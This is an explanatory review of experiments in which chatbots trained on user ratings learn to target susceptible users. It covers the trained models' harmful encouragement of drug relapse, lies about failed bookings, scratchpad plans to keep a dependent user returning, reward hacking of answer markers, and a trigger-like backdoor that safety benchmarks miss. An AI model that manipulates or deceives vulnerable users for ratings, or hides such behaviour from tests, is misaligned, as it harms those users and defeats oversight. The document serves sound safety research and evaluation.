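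Selecting extreme conversations for training may have made learning easier. The published pseudocode ranks all conversations in a round together. If the researchers ranked the mixed population this way, many honest replies to susceptible users would have landed in the bottom sixteenth, because those users rated the starting model 2.5 points lower than resistant users did. Training would then have made honest replies to people with gullible profiles less likely, even before any manipulation succeeded. Later, the 2% of users who were susceptible would supply 32% of the positive examples if all their conversations reached the top sixteenth. Real feedback would have a similar effect only if susceptible people gave thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings much more often than others.

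Harmful behaviour also stayed within the therapy setting when susceptible users were rare. The model trained only on susceptible therapy users became more agreeable about politics, where its average rating rose from 6.76 to 9.56. The model trained with 2% susceptible users scored 6.60 on politics, within the margin of error of the starting model's score. Its ratings in the booking and advice settings also barely changed, so a company that checked it on other tasks would have seen little difference.

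### Which cues were enough

A profile that describes someone as gullible is an unusually clear cue. Williams and colleagues also ran tests in which half of the users were susceptible and the cues were less obvious.

| What differed between the two groups | Result |
|---|---|
| Favourite colour in the profile | The model targeted users who liked red, and learned to do so faster than with gullible profiles |
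| Opening messages, fairly clearly, with no profile | The model again learned faster than with gullible profiles |
| Opening messages, subtly, with no profile | The model struggled to tell users apart with one turn but did better with two |
| Nothing at the start | Over two turns, the model easily learned harmful behaviour but often misjudged users |

In the test with subtle differences, a human reader would find it hard to tell resistant users from susceptible ones by their openings. For example, one resistant user describes the rush of the casino and asks what harm one more game could do, while a susceptible user has worked out a lottery system and asks whether it's worth trying for a few weeks.

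When the openings were identical, the chatbot had to rely on the user's second message. A language model wrote that message too. Its prompt included what the user wanted to do and an instruction to press the chatbot for decisive answers. Real people may reveal less in one message.

In the last two tests, 75% of conversations with susceptible users were harmful, compared with 20% of those with resistant users. Williams and colleagues estimate that the highest possible figure for susceptible users was about 90%, because these tests left out the user profiles. Without a profile describing the user as gullible, GPT-4o-mini did not rate encouragement as harmful on milder topics such as overeating.

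In the main experiment too, this quirk may have led GPT-4o-mini to count the same encouragement as harmful when the profile described a gullible person and as harmless when it described an independent one, which would exaggerate the difference in treatment. But the simulated users' ratings, which don't depend on that judgement, also indicate that the model treated the two groups differently.

### What the same errors would cost when susceptible users are rare

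The results with identical openings come from an even mix of users, where mistakes are cheap. The therapy ratings allow a rough estimate of how the cost changes with the share of susceptible users. Going from the starting model to the one trained only on susceptible users raised susceptible users' ratings by 4.31 points and lowered resistant users' by 5.37. If these are the gain $g$ and the loss $c$, harmful encouragement raises the expected rating only when the chance that the user is susceptible exceeds

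$$\frac{5.37}{4.31+5.37} \approx 55\%$$

When half of users are susceptible, a cue that is 1.25 times as common among them as among other users is enough to reach that threshold. When only 2% are susceptible, the cue must be about 61 times as common.

Suppose that a chatbot kept giving harmful replies to 75% of susceptible users and 20% of resistant ones as susceptible users became rarer.

| Share of users who are susceptible | Share of harmful replies that go to susceptible users | Change in average rating compared with honesty |
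|---|---|---|
| 50% | 79% | +1.08 |
| 20% | 48% | −0.21 |
| 10% | 29% | −0.64 |
| 2% | 7% | −0.99 |

This behaviour stops increasing reward once fewer than about a quarter of users are susceptible. If only 2% were susceptible, it would mostly harm resistant users, and their bad ratings would train the model to do it less. With further training, the model would probably manipulate only people whose second message was unusually revealing, so fewer users in both groups would receive harmful replies.

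In one of the paper's experiments, the model found a 2% minority of users when profiles described them as gullible. In another, it picked up subtle cues when half of all users were susceptible. It is less clear whether the model could find a 2% minority from subtle cues, and the calculation suggests that it would succeed only with the people who are easiest to recognize.

### Why paid annotators are harder to single out

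Paid annotators are harder to target because the model normally has no information about them. Williams and colleagues argue that it can then learn only what raises ratings on average. If annotators rated replies as the simulated therapy users did, harmful encouragement would raise the average rating only when more than 55% of annotators were susceptible.

Averaging does not protect against tricks that work on nearly everyone. An annotator who can't see the booking tool's error is as easy to fool as a customer, and so is a language model rating replies in the annotator's place. Williams and colleagues cite a study by Wen and colleagues, which found that RLHF can lead models to mislead real annotators about factual and coding questions. Williams and colleagues consider this a conservative guide to what would happen with users, because annotators should be harder to game. The study is good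 evidence that real people's ratings can reward deception, but it provides little evidence about whether manipulation concentrates on the most susceptible users, since the deception worked on annotators in general.

Williams and colleagues trained one model for all users, and they expect the problem to get worse if companies train a separate add-on for each person. They also suggest that someone could, perhaps unintentionally, use ratings to teach a chatbot harmful behaviour that appears only with that person's profile.

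### Other models and the chatbot's written reasoning

The researchers repeated the training on three versions of Gemma-2, a family of models from Google, with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. Harmful behaviour rose significantly in these models too, although the researchers put less effort into tuning the training. So feedback gaming isn't limited to Llama, but these runs don't show whether the Gemma models would also single out a small minority of users.

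Early experiments used a version of expert iteration, which trains only on the best conversations and ignores the worst. The results were similar, but training was slower and less reliable. One would expect this if the model learns partly from low ratings for honest replies.

Williams and colleagues trained a model with 10% susceptible users and no scratchpad. To see how it would explain its behaviour, they then asked it to write out its reasoning in a private scratchpad before replying. One simulated user, Pedro, had been off methamphetamine for three days and was thinking of taking some to stay awake at work. When his profile described him as overly dependent on the chatbot, the model's reasoning mentioned that dependence and included a plan to validate his beliefs so that he would keep coming back. When his profile described him as open to other ways of managing stress, the plan was to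 remind him of the dangers of relapse.

In its scratchpad, the model almost always presented harmful advice as good for the user. Williams and colleagues call this "RL-induced motivated reasoning", after people's habit of justifying what they already want to do. In rare cases, the model wrote openly that it aimed to exploit the user's vulnerabilities. Writing out its reasoning almost never stopped the model from giving harmful advice. In an extreme test, according to the profile, thousands of doctors were certain the drug would kill the user, and the model advised against it in only one of 20 replies.

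Such text is weak evidence about how the model selects a reply, because earlier research has found that written reasoning can differ from the process that produces the answer, and because the researchers' instructions pushed the model hard to keep looking for deeper motives. A simpler test gives firmer evidence. When a user with no profile asked whether to try methamphetamine, the model advised strongly against it, but it recommended the drug when the researchers added two lines saying that the user depended on the chatbot and took its words as absolute truth.

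Security researchers call this kind of hidden behaviour a *backdoor*. The model acts normally until a particular trigger appears in its input. An attacker usually plants a backdoor, but this one arose from ordinary training on ratings. Standard tests for flattery and toxicity found no change in the model trained with 2% susceptible users, possibly because the tests did not contain the trigger.

### Objections and replies

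The most obvious weakness is that the ratings came from simulated users rather than real people. Williams and colleagues reply that repeatedly deploying a model and collecting ratings from real users would be very expensive, and could be unethical here. They also argue that simulated users don't need to resemble most people. If training can target 2% of users, only a small minority of real people need to rate harmful replies highly. Some may like validation, others may rate a reply before its bad effects appear, and a few may deliberately reward harmful behaviour.

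That reply addresses whether such people exist, but not how reliably they give feedback. The simulated users follow fixed instructions, so a susceptible one rewards validation every time. A real person might enjoy encouragement to drink one evening and resent it the next morning. After a talk on the experiment, an audience member asked whether being gameable depends on a person's momentary state, such as being hungry when offered bacon. Carroll, in *Targeted Manipulation & Deception*, answered that the researchers had set gameability through fixed character traits. If susceptibility varies over time, a stored profile is a poorer cue than it was in the experiment, and the current conversation may be a better one.

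The chatbot and its rater were also usually copies of the same model, so the chatbot could in principle raise its scores by exploiting quirks of the rating model that no human shares. This probably doesn't explain the main result, because the replies gave susceptible users the validation they wanted according to the rating instructions. But it makes the size of the rating gains a poor guide to the ratings real people would give.

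Critics could also say the profiles are exaggerated, since few real chatbots store a note saying that a user considers their advice infallible. The tests with favourite colours and without profiles partly answer this objection. In the forum post, Williams and colleagues write that training with enough data should in principle pick up any difference in users' backgrounds or first messages. They used the stored profile partly as a substitute for what a chatbot could learn about someone over a very long conversation. But the calculation above suggests that small differences matter much less when susceptible users are rare.

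In the forum discussion, one commenter asked whether safety tests would reveal the harm if they included susceptible users' profiles, and whether a company could afford to run such tests regularly for every user's stored memory. The research team replied that the tests could be cheap enough, but would probably catch only some of the harmful behaviour. Another commenter, responding to a draft, asked whether training on user feedback "can lead" to manipulation or reliably does. The reply was that it reliably did so in the experiments, which suggests that it can in real use.

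The therapy conversations in the main experiment had only one reply, so they don't show what happens when a chatbot talks to the same person for months. Williams and colleagues expect manipulation to become more effective as methods for training over long conversations improve. The prediction is reasonable, but their runs of up to ten turns don't yet support it.

The models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2, also date from 2024 and are far less capable than the leading chatbots of late 2026. Newer models should recognize subtle cues better, which would make targeting easier, but stronger safety training could make manipulative replies too rare for further training to reinforce. Eshuijs and colleagues have since trained a wider range of language models on simulated users of both types.

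## Training experiments on what strengthens or weakens the effect

The therapy experiment doesn't show how much targeting depends on the chatbot, the training method and the signs that reveal who is susceptible. Eshuijs and colleagues varied the chatbot and the signs, and used a different training method. They trained 11 chat models from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama and Yi families, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Half of the simulated users were susceptible. The researchers trained each model three times in each of three settings.

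Larger models exploited susceptible users less in therapy conversations, but more when they gave general advice or discussed politics.

### How the researchers measured exploitation

The therapy setting closely follows the one Williams and colleagues built. One susceptible user, a marketing manager, is thinking of drinking wine to help her focus on a project. According to her profile, she finds comfort in being told what to do.

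The other two settings have no profiles, so only a user's wording shows whether they are susceptible. In the advice setting, users ask a general-purpose chatbot whether to try something harmful for the first time. One user, a 23-year-old aspiring fashion model, asked about smoking to stay thin and clearly wanted a yes. A Llama model replied that "you'd be a fool not to try". When a stressed new parent mentioned smoking but asked for healthier options, the model suggested relaxation techniques. In the political setting, susceptible users want agreement with their ideology, while resistant users want a balanced answer.

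The original messages in these two settings varied too little, so the researchers had a language model rewrite some of them. In the advice setting, it rewrote only susceptible users' messages, to make them seek approval more openly. The chatbots may therefore have picked up on traces of the rewriting as well as the tone. This is less of a concern in the politics setting, where the rewritten messages came from resistant users for two ideologies and from susceptible users for the other two.

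The training method was group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The chatbot writes several replies to the same message, five in this experiment, and a second language model rates each one as the user would. In its usual form, GRPO then gives reply $i$ the score

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{s}$$

where $r_i$ is the reply's rating, $\bar{r}$ is the group's average rating, and $s$ is the standard deviation within the group. Training makes replies with positive scores more likely and replies with negative scores less likely.

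The earlier experiment used KTO and compared replies given to different users, so an honest reply could count as bad just because susceptible users gave lower ratings. Under GRPO, an honest reply counts as bad only if the same user preferred the chatbot's other replies. GRPO also discards the size of the difference between ratings, so ratings of 5, 5, 5, 5 and 6 produce the same scores as 1, 1, 1, 1 and 10.

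Each run had 300 steps with two user messages per step, for a total of 600 messages and 3,000 replies. GPT-4.1-mini scored the replies for harmful encouragement or, in politics, for uncritical agreement. The *exploitation gap* is the difference between the scores for susceptible and resistant users. Eshuijs and colleagues recorded its highest value during training. The gap measures selective behaviour rather than total harm, so a chatbot that gives everyone the same harmful advice has a gap of zero.

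To check these scores, the three researchers rated 150 replies without seeing which model had written them. GPT-4.1-mini's ratings agreed with theirs almost as well as theirs agreed with one another (0.79 against 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement). It rated the advice replies less harmful than they did, averaging 2.5 against their 3.3 on a five-point scale. Eshuijs and colleagues argue that such an offset cancels out when one group's score is subtracted from the other's. That is true only if the offset is the same for both groups, which the check can't confirm because 142 of the 150 replies went to susceptible users.

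### Why model size had opposite effects

A rank correlation compares two orderings of the same models, here by size and by exploitation gap. It is 1 if the orderings match and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. The table also gives the correlation with capability, a combined score on standard tests.

| Setting | How the chatbot can recognize susceptible users | Correlation of gap with size | Correlation of gap with capability |
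|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Traits in a profile | −0.84 | −0.63 |
| General advice | Wording of the message | +0.81 | +0.90 |
| Politics | Wording of the message | +0.72 | +0.76 |

With only 11 models, a single model can change the results a lot. The therapy and advice results kept their direction and most of their strength whichever model the researchers left out. In politics, leaving out one model could cut the correlation with size to 0.12, so that result is much less secure.

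The therapy and advice settings involve similar requests, so the researchers changed the advice setting step by step until it resembled therapy. The changes were cumulative, and the advice topics stayed the same.

| Change to the advice setting | Link between model size and exploitation |
|---|---|
| The chatbot's instructions describe it as a therapist | The positive link disappears |
| Profiles describe susceptible users as vulnerable | The link moves slightly towards the therapy result, but varies widely |
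| Both groups' messages come from the same pool, so wording no longer separates them | The link comes close to the negative one in therapy |

Eshuijs and colleagues conclude that larger models respond more cautiously to a therapist's role and to a stated vulnerability, but are also better at detecting and exploiting an approval-seeking tone. In the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, a cue can help the system recognize a susceptible user and can also affect how likely the system was, before training, to manipulate that user. A profile that calls someone easily led clearly identifies that person as susceptible but may also trigger caution, as the word "gullible" may have done in the earlier experiment.

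The changes were cumulative, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen if the researchers removed the wording differences without making the chatbot a therapist. They also didn't test whether it matters that therapy users have an ongoing problem while advice users are considering a first step.

### High ratings without harmful advice

Larger models in the therapy setting often earned high ratings with harmless replies. Eshuijs and colleagues looked at each model's ten highest-reward replies to susceptible users, and those from larger models were generally much less harmful.

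Harmfulness explained 65% of the variation in susceptible users' ratings in politics, 29% in general advice and 5% in therapy. Adding simple features of the text, such as questions and stock warnings, raised these figures to 70%, 48% and 24%. Cautious phrases lowered ratings in all three settings, and referring the user to a professional lowered them in therapy and general advice. A chatbot could therefore raise its ratings without endorsing the user's plan, by replacing standard warnings with questions about the user's situation.

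Most therapy replies were fairly safe, so ratings had little variation in harmfulness to reflect. The 5% therefore doesn't prove that harmful encouragement earned little reward in therapy. In the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, the model with the highest reward in this comparison was also the most harmful, which suggests that manipulation still increased reward somewhat.

The simulated ratings are also uncertain. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated a sample of the same replies, its rating was within one point of the original only 12% of the time, compared with 82% for the harmfulness scores. The instructions gave only one sentence on what each user wanted, so the rating model had to infer the user's other tastes. Real users might reward different replies, and that could change which models learn to exploit them.

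### Safety training as a buffer

GRPO is an *on-policy* method, meaning the chatbot learns only from replies it has just produced. If safety training has made harmful replies very rare, GRPO has few of them to reinforce. Eshuijs and colleagues call this protection a safety buffer.

The researchers trained two base models, which haven't yet been turned into chatbots, to test whether protection against learning to exploit users comes from safety training or from size. Both had about 7 billion parameters and developed large exploitation gaps in therapy, similar to those of the smallest chat models. Chat models of the same size showed little or no exploitation, so size alone doesn't provide the protection. However, turning a base model into a chatbot also teaches it to follow instructions and hold a conversation, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of safety training.

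The effect can also appear late in training. The gap for the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model stayed at zero for the first half of training, then rose sharply and overtook those of the two smallest Qwen models. The 7-billion and 14-billion versions also started at zero but ended with much smaller gaps. Eshuijs and colleagues suggest that safety training held the 4-billion model back at first, and that its greater ability made exploitation more effective once it began. Tests that stopped halfway through training would have missed this rise, and longer training might have changed the results for the larger models too.

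The researchers also couldn't tell from the untrained chatbots which would fail. They generated 100 replies from each and found no significant correlation between the initial gap and model size. They also measured how probable harmful replies were relative to safe ones for each model. Within families, this relative probability was usually lower for more capable models, even in the settings where they later exploited people more. This is a problem for a simple version of the buffer idea, which predicts that the models initially least likely to give harmful replies will be the safest.

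Eshuijs and colleagues expect the buffer to be weaker under methods that train on replies the chatbot would rarely or never write, such as when a company trains a new model on old conversations from a less careful one. They also suspect that KTO's selection of extremes weakens the buffer, although both experiments trained on the chatbot's own replies. They didn't run KTO themselves to test this.

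### What changes when susceptible users are rare

Training has far more chances to reward manipulation when half the users are susceptible than when only 2% are, as in the earlier experiment. Suppose a safety-trained chatbot initially gives a susceptible user harmful encouragement once in 1,000 replies. If every user gets the same number of replies, this happens in one of every 2,000 replies overall when half the users are susceptible, and in one of every 50,000 when 2% are.

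Williams and colleagues list 160 starting situations per environment in each round of KTO, with one conversation per situation. Eshuijs and colleagues take this to mean 160 conversations per round. If the figure applies to each of the 12 therapy topics, such as gambling and theft, a round has 1,920 conversations. The table covers both readings.

| Training | Share of users who are susceptible | Replies to susceptible users | Chance that at least one is harmful |
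|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, whole run of 300 steps | 50% | 1,500 | 78% |
| GRPO, whole run of 300 steps | 2% | 60 | 6% |
| KTO, one round of 160 conversations | 50% | 80 | 8% |
| KTO, one round of 160 conversations | 2% | About 3 | 0.3% |
| KTO, one round of 1,920 conversations | 50% | 960 | 62% |
| KTO, one round of 1,920 conversations | 2% | About 38 | 4% |

With 2% susceptible users, the GRPO run would include only about 12 messages from them. It would probably end before the chatbot learned anything specific about them, so a reassuring result would be weak evidence. A run with 7,500 steps would bring the number back up to 300. The original runs took 15 to 40 minutes each, so this one would take roughly 6 to 17 hours on the same hardware.

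A rare success has more influence under KTO. If a conversation with a harmful reply ranks among the ten best of 160, it becomes one of only 20 training examples. This may help explain how the earlier experiment found a 2% minority.

GRPO also gives rare susceptible users some protection while the chatbot can't recognize them, because it discards the size of rating differences. If the replies in each group differ mainly in how manipulative they are, one susceptible user pushes the chatbot towards manipulation about as strongly as one resistant user pushes it away, even if the susceptible user's rating rises much more. When 2% of users are susceptible, the total push away from manipulation is about 49 times as strong as the push towards it. Once the chatbot can recognize susceptible users, this protection disappears, and even a small rating gain can produce a strong push towards manipulating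 them.

An experiment on mathematics problems shows how the frequency of a behaviour affects its discovery. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, used GRPO to train a small model whose answers another language model marked. Some of these markers accept empty answers, such as a single bracket or the words "Thought process:". The researchers predicted which trick the model would exploit first from its *exposure*:

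$$\text{exposure} = N \times \hat{p} \times a$$

Here $N$ is the number of replies per training step, $\hat{p}$ is how often the starting model uses the trick, and $a$ is how often the marker accepts it. The model used the tricks so rarely on its own that the researchers had to teach them to it first. Three runs without this preparation produced no exploitation in 300 steps. In the 12 main runs where exploitation occurred, the trick with the highest exposure always took hold first, and the time this took was roughly inversely proportional to its exposure.

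For manipulation, exposure also depends on the share of susceptible users. Making them 25 times rarer cuts exposure by a factor of 25, so if the same relationship holds, the chatbot would still learn to exploit them but would take about 25 times as long.

The analogy is loose, because an empty answer can earn a reward on any problem, whereas harmful encouragement pleases only some users. In the main runs, Lyu and colleagues saw no model exploit a trick with an exposure below about 1.9 rewarded replies per step. That threshold probably doesn't apply to chatbots, since it depends on the task and on how much each training step changes the model.

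Their model exploited the marker only on hard problems, where honest attempts rarely earned a reward. A susceptible user who dislikes every honest reply creates a similar situation. If he likes only the one manipulative reply in a group of five, GRPO gives that reply a score of 1.79, but the score falls to 0.45 if he likes three of the honest replies just as much. Teaching a chatbot to give honest replies that susceptible users like could therefore make it learn manipulation more slowly and manipulate less often by the end of training.

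In several runs, the model learned one trick first and later switched to another that the marker accepted more often. A chatbot might likewise start with mild agreement and move on to stronger manipulation that earns better ratings.

### Other experiments with mixed users

*Lowering the Bar for Everyone* (2026) describes training a chatbot for user satisfaction in a population where some users want validation even when they are at fault. When the chatbot could identify these users, it learned to target them, as in the earlier experiment. When their goal was hidden, it became more willing to endorse anyone who was at fault, including users who had explicitly asked for the opposite. It could still tell who was at fault, but it lowered its standard for approval.

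This supports the prediction that selective manipulation requires cues. It also shows that hiding users' types can spread harmful behaviour to everyone instead of ending it.

Experiments that instruct chatbots without training them offer some evidence about newer models. When Jiang and colleagues promised their open-source models 100 points for each sale and told them to consider the customer's wants and fears, the effects of disclosing distress and money trouble grew by more than half, to 11.6 and 15.8 percentage points respectively. When they told the models to hide the goal, the effect of disclosing distress disappeared, but the effect of disclosing money trouble hardly changed.

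Newer models differed sharply. Given a plain sales goal, the newest Gemini model tested exploited distress and money trouble much more than the open-source average, with increases of 19.4 and 21.6 points. GPT-5.4-mini was 6.7 points less likely to exploit customers who said money was tight than those who said it wasn't. It advised one such customer not to pay for the seat selection it had been told to sell. GPT-6.1-sol almost never promoted the seller's option. The ability to notice a vulnerability therefore doesn't determine how a model uses it.

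## What safety training, filters and benchmarks missed

A developer who can't predict which chatbots will exploit susceptible users can try to prevent the behaviour during training or detect it afterwards.

### How a small group disappears in test results

Suppose 2% of users are susceptible, and a chatbot gives no harmful replies before it is trained on ratings. If after training it gives them to 90% of the susceptible users and to nobody else, the average rate of harmful replies rises by only 1.8 percentage points (0.02 × 0.9).

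A developer may miss manipulation of a small group of users if the test is noisy. For example, a test might flag 10% of the old version's replies to all users, while for the new version it flags 90% of replies to susceptible users and still 10% of replies to everyone else. If 2% of users are susceptible, the overall rate rises from 10% to 11.6%, and the developer would need about 3,000 test conversations with each version for that difference to reach two standard errors. If only one user in 1,000 is susceptible, the rate rises by 0.08 percentage points, and the developer would need more than a million conversations with each version. The same dilution affects A/B tests such as OpenAI's, which compare users' average reactions to two versions.

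A tester could instead look for a single bad conversation. If a share $p$ of users is susceptible, a random sample of $n$ users includes at least one of them with probability $1-(1-p)^n$, which reaches 95% when $n$ is about $3/p$.

| Share of users who are susceptible | Users needed for a 95% chance of including one | Users needed to include 30 on average |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | About 150 | 1,500 |
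| 1 in 1,000 | About 3,000 | 30,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | About 300,000 | 3 million |

The tester also has to recognize the harmful reply. Suppose that one user in 1,000 is susceptible and a judge model wrongly flags 1% of honest replies. In 10,000 conversations, it flags about 100 honest replies along with nine harmful ones. Someone has to read all the flagged replies to find the nine, and an overall flag rate of 1.09% gives testers little reason to do so.

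These figures apply to a tester who draws users from the real population, with their profiles and earlier conversations intact. A benchmark usually consists of fixed prompts with no user profile. If none of the prompts contains the cue, the chatbot answers all of them as it would answer a resistant user, so adding more prompts without the cue would not reveal the manipulation.

### Adding safety data and filtering conversations

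Williams and colleagues tried to prevent harmful behaviour by mixing general safety data into every round of training. They used two public collections of paired replies, HH-RLHF from Anthropic and PKU-SafeRLHF, treating the preferred reply in each pair as a good example and the other as a bad one. Harmful behaviour fell only a little, even when 75% of the training data came from such collections, but the models' scores on tests for flattery and toxicity improved. Some models looked safer than they had before any training on ratings.

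The earlier argument about separate contexts suggests why. Safety examples teach the chatbot how to answer prompts like those in the safety data, but susceptible users' ratings still determine what it learns in conversations with them. If the chatbot can tell the two situations apart, it can answer safety prompts well and still manipulate susceptible users for high ratings. The benchmarks probably resemble the safety data more than a therapy session, so scores improve while the harm continues. On this reasoning, safety data should work better if it includes profiles like the trusting Mateo's, with honest replies marked as good, which general collections lack.

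A developer could produce these misleading scores unintentionally. Williams and colleagues expect companies to mix in safety data anyway, because training on ratings can otherwise erode a model's earlier safety training.

Using a second language model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data helped in some settings but left subtler harm in others.

### Benchmarks after training

Williams and colleagues then checked whether public benchmarks would detect manipulation in the trained models. They chose two tests of *sycophancy* (the tendency to flatter users or agree with them unduly) and one of toxicity.

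| Benchmark | Material | Sign of a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy in answers | 1,070 quiz questions, with and without the user's opinion about the answer | Accuracy changes with the user's opinion |
| Sycophancy in feedback | 210 prompts asking for feedback on arguments, poems or maths solutions, with and without a remark such as "I really like the argument" | Feedback becomes more positive or negative to suit the user |
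| Toxicity | 400 unfinished sentences, each completed 25 times | At least one of the 25 completions is toxic |

Training often left these scores unchanged even when every user was susceptible. The scores of the model trained with 2% susceptible users didn't change.

Dilution can't explain the result for the models trained only on susceptible users. The therapy version gave harmful encouragement to resistant users too, so prompts seeking such encouragement would have easily revealed it. The benchmarks cover different behaviour. A chatbot can encourage a relapse without changing its answers to quiz questions, and in a warm tone that no toxicity test would flag.

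The models gave harmful replies both on the topics they had trained on and on related topics that the researchers had kept out of training. A model trained to give personal advice also consistently lied about failed bookings. The benchmarks lacked the cue that triggered harmful replies from the model trained with 2% susceptible users.

### Benchmarks as predictors

Eshuijs and colleagues studied whether a model's benchmark scores before training on ratings predict how selectively it exploits susceptible users afterwards. They used scores from earlier work by Ren and colleagues, who had found that most safety benchmarks mainly measure general capability and that a few do so only weakly. The table shows the rank correlation between each score and the exploitation gap across the 11 models. Higher scores mean safer behaviour, so a useful predictor should have a strongly negative correlation.

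| Benchmark | Therapy | General advice | Politics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | +0.31 | −0.87 | −0.57 |
| Ethical conduct in text games | +0.13 | −0.05 | −0.28 |
| Social bias (BBQ) | +0.19 | −0.07 | −0.28 |
| Social bias (CrowS-Pairs) | −0.11 | +0.01 | +0.27 |
| Discrimination in decisions | −0.64 | +0.57 | +0.65 |
| Accuracy of stated confidence | +0.44 | −0.11 | −0.15 |
| Resistance to jailbreaks | −0.09 | +0.07 | +0.21 |

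Eshuijs and colleagues conclude that most safety benchmarks don't predict exploitation, with sycophancy as the exception. In the advice setting, models that scored as less sycophantic developed much smaller gaps. The researchers suggest that both results depend on the ability to infer from a message what the user wants to hear. In the therapy setting, where a profile states the user's vulnerability, the correlation is weak and has the wrong sign.

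The advice result holds whichever model the researchers leave out, but in politics leaving out a single model can eliminate or reverse the correlation. A developer may also learn little from the sycophancy score beyond how capable the model is. In the advice setting, the gap correlates with capability at +0.90 and with the sycophancy score at −0.87. Capability and the score must therefore correlate with each other at about −0.57 or a more negative value, so the more capable of these models tended to be more sycophantic. Eleven models are too few to determine whether capability or sycophancy explains the gap.

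The discrimination benchmark's correlations are statistically significant in therapy and politics, but with opposite signs. Their signs match those for model size in all three settings, so the benchmark may simply reflect size. With 21 correlations in the table, about one would be significant at the 5% level by chance alone.

### Measures that would register the harm

In the earlier example, the chatbot gives harmful replies to 90% of the 2% of users who are susceptible and to nobody else, so a test's result depends heavily on which conversations the tester compares.

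| Measure | Result | What the tester needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Average over all users | 1.8% | Nothing about individual users |
| Gap between susceptible and resistant users | 90 points | Which users are susceptible |
| Average among the worst-affected 2% of users | 90% | How often each user receives harmful replies |
| Difference between prompts that differ only in the cue | 90 points | Which cue the chatbot relies on |

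Eshuijs and colleagues adapted the gap between groups from research on algorithmic fairness, which compares how a system treats different groups. They assigned the users to groups themselves, whereas a company would have to infer who is susceptible. Even rough labels can reveal the gap. Suppose the tester uses the earlier cue, which flags 90% of susceptible users and 5% of the others, while the chatbot identifies susceptible users perfectly. Then 24% of the flagged users receive harmful replies, compared with 0.2% of everyone else. That difference is easy to see in a few hundred conversations if the tester includes enough users from the smaller group. Since the gap doesn't measure total harm, the tester should also report the rate for each group.

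An average over the worst-affected users requires no labels, but it requires several conversations with each user. With one conversation per user, a chatbot that gives every user a 1.8% chance of a harmful reply produces the same result as one that targets the susceptible. Either way, 1.8% of users receive a harmful reply, so the worst-affected 2% have a harm rate of 90%. After 20 conversations per user, the worst-affected 2% have received about 18 harmful replies each from the targeting chatbot, but only about two each from the other.

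Testers can use paired prompts without a representative sample and without knowing how common susceptible users are. The tester gives the chatbot the same message twice and changes only the possible cue, as with the two Mateos. If the cue raises the rate of harmful replies from zero to 90%, ten pairs are plenty. If it raises the rate from 1% to 3%, the tester needs about 400 pairs for the difference to reach two standard errors.

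Testers have to guess which cue the chatbot responds to. A tester who tries profiles of gullible people would miss a chatbot that had learned to target people who own red things, as one did in the colour experiment. Testing 50 traits one at a time is feasible, but the chatbot might respond only to a combination, and 50 traits form 1,225 pairs. Single-message tests would also miss a cue that appears only in a user's second message.

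The judge that scores the replies should not receive the profile, because it could then report a difference between two identical replies, as GPT-4o-mini may have done in the therapy experiment. But without the profile, the judge can't account for the fact that the same advice can hurt a vulnerable person more. The paired test therefore measures whether the chatbot treats people differently, and the tester has to assess the resulting harm separately.

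The developer can test the chatbot on conversations like those used in training, which contain whatever cues it learned. Williams and colleagues recommend carefully inspecting flagged replies from such conversations, but note that only whoever trained the model can do this. An outside tester without the training data has to guess the cue. They also note that language models used as judges recognized open encouragement in the therapy and politics settings but often missed subtler harm in the booking and advice settings.

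### Forecasting rare behaviour from small tests

Some researchers try to predict failures that a test is too small to contain. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, start from each prompt's *elicitation probability*, the chance that a reply to it shows the unwanted behaviour. A prompt that produces a safe reply today may still have a probability of one in 1,000 of producing a harmful one. If the prompts used after release have probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_n$ and each receives one reply, the chance of at least one harmful reply is

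$$1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i)$$

The prompts with the highest probabilities often account for much of this risk, so the method forecasts how high those probabilities will be in a larger set. Let $Q(n)$ be the probability that only one prompt in $n$ reaches or exceeds. Jones and colleagues transform it to

$$\psi(n) = -\ln(-\ln Q(n))$$

and use a result from extreme value theory, the statistics of unusually large values. For many distributions, $\psi(n)$ rises along a nearly straight line as $\ln n$ increases. They fit the line to the ten riskiest prompts in the test and extend it.

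For example, suppose that the riskiest prompt in 100 has a 0.03% chance of producing a harmful reply, and the riskiest in 1,000 has a 1.8% chance. Extending this trend gives about 14% for the riskiest in 10,000 and 37% for the riskiest in 100,000. A developer could therefore expect harmful replies after release even though no prompt in the test usually produces one.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, and on whether chatbots chose to seek power or avoid being shut down. In the misuse tests, they used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. Across all the misuse settings, 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value, rising to 86% for forecasts from 900 prompts to 90,000. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method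 that fitted a curve to all the prompts instead of only the riskiest.

Estimating the probabilities can be expensive. If a harmful reply occurs once in 10,000 tries, a tester who generates 500 replies has a 95% chance of finding none. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, reduce the cost with a technique called *importance sampling*. They adjust the model's internal activity to create an unsafe version that gives harmful replies more often, generate replies from that version, and correct for the difference. If $p(x)$ is the original model's probability of giving reply $x$, $q(x)$ is the unsafe version's, and $h(x)$ is 1 for a harmful reply and 0 for any other, the estimate from $k$ replies is

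$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,h(x_i)$$

Suppose the unsafe version gives harmful replies half the time, and each of those replies is 5,000 times as likely as under the original model. Of 500 replies, about 250 are harmful, and each counts as 1/5,000 of a harmful reply. Dividing their total by 500 gives an estimate of one in 10,000, which is the correct rate for the original model.

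In experiments, the method matched estimates from direct sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer replies. It worked for harmful requests and for leading questions that invite sycophancy. The results also show that a single reply is a poor test of whether a model can respond harmfully to a request. When Llama-3.1-8B gave its most likely reply to each of 313 harmful requests, only 1.6% of the replies were harmful. With 10,000 randomly sampled replies per request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful reply.

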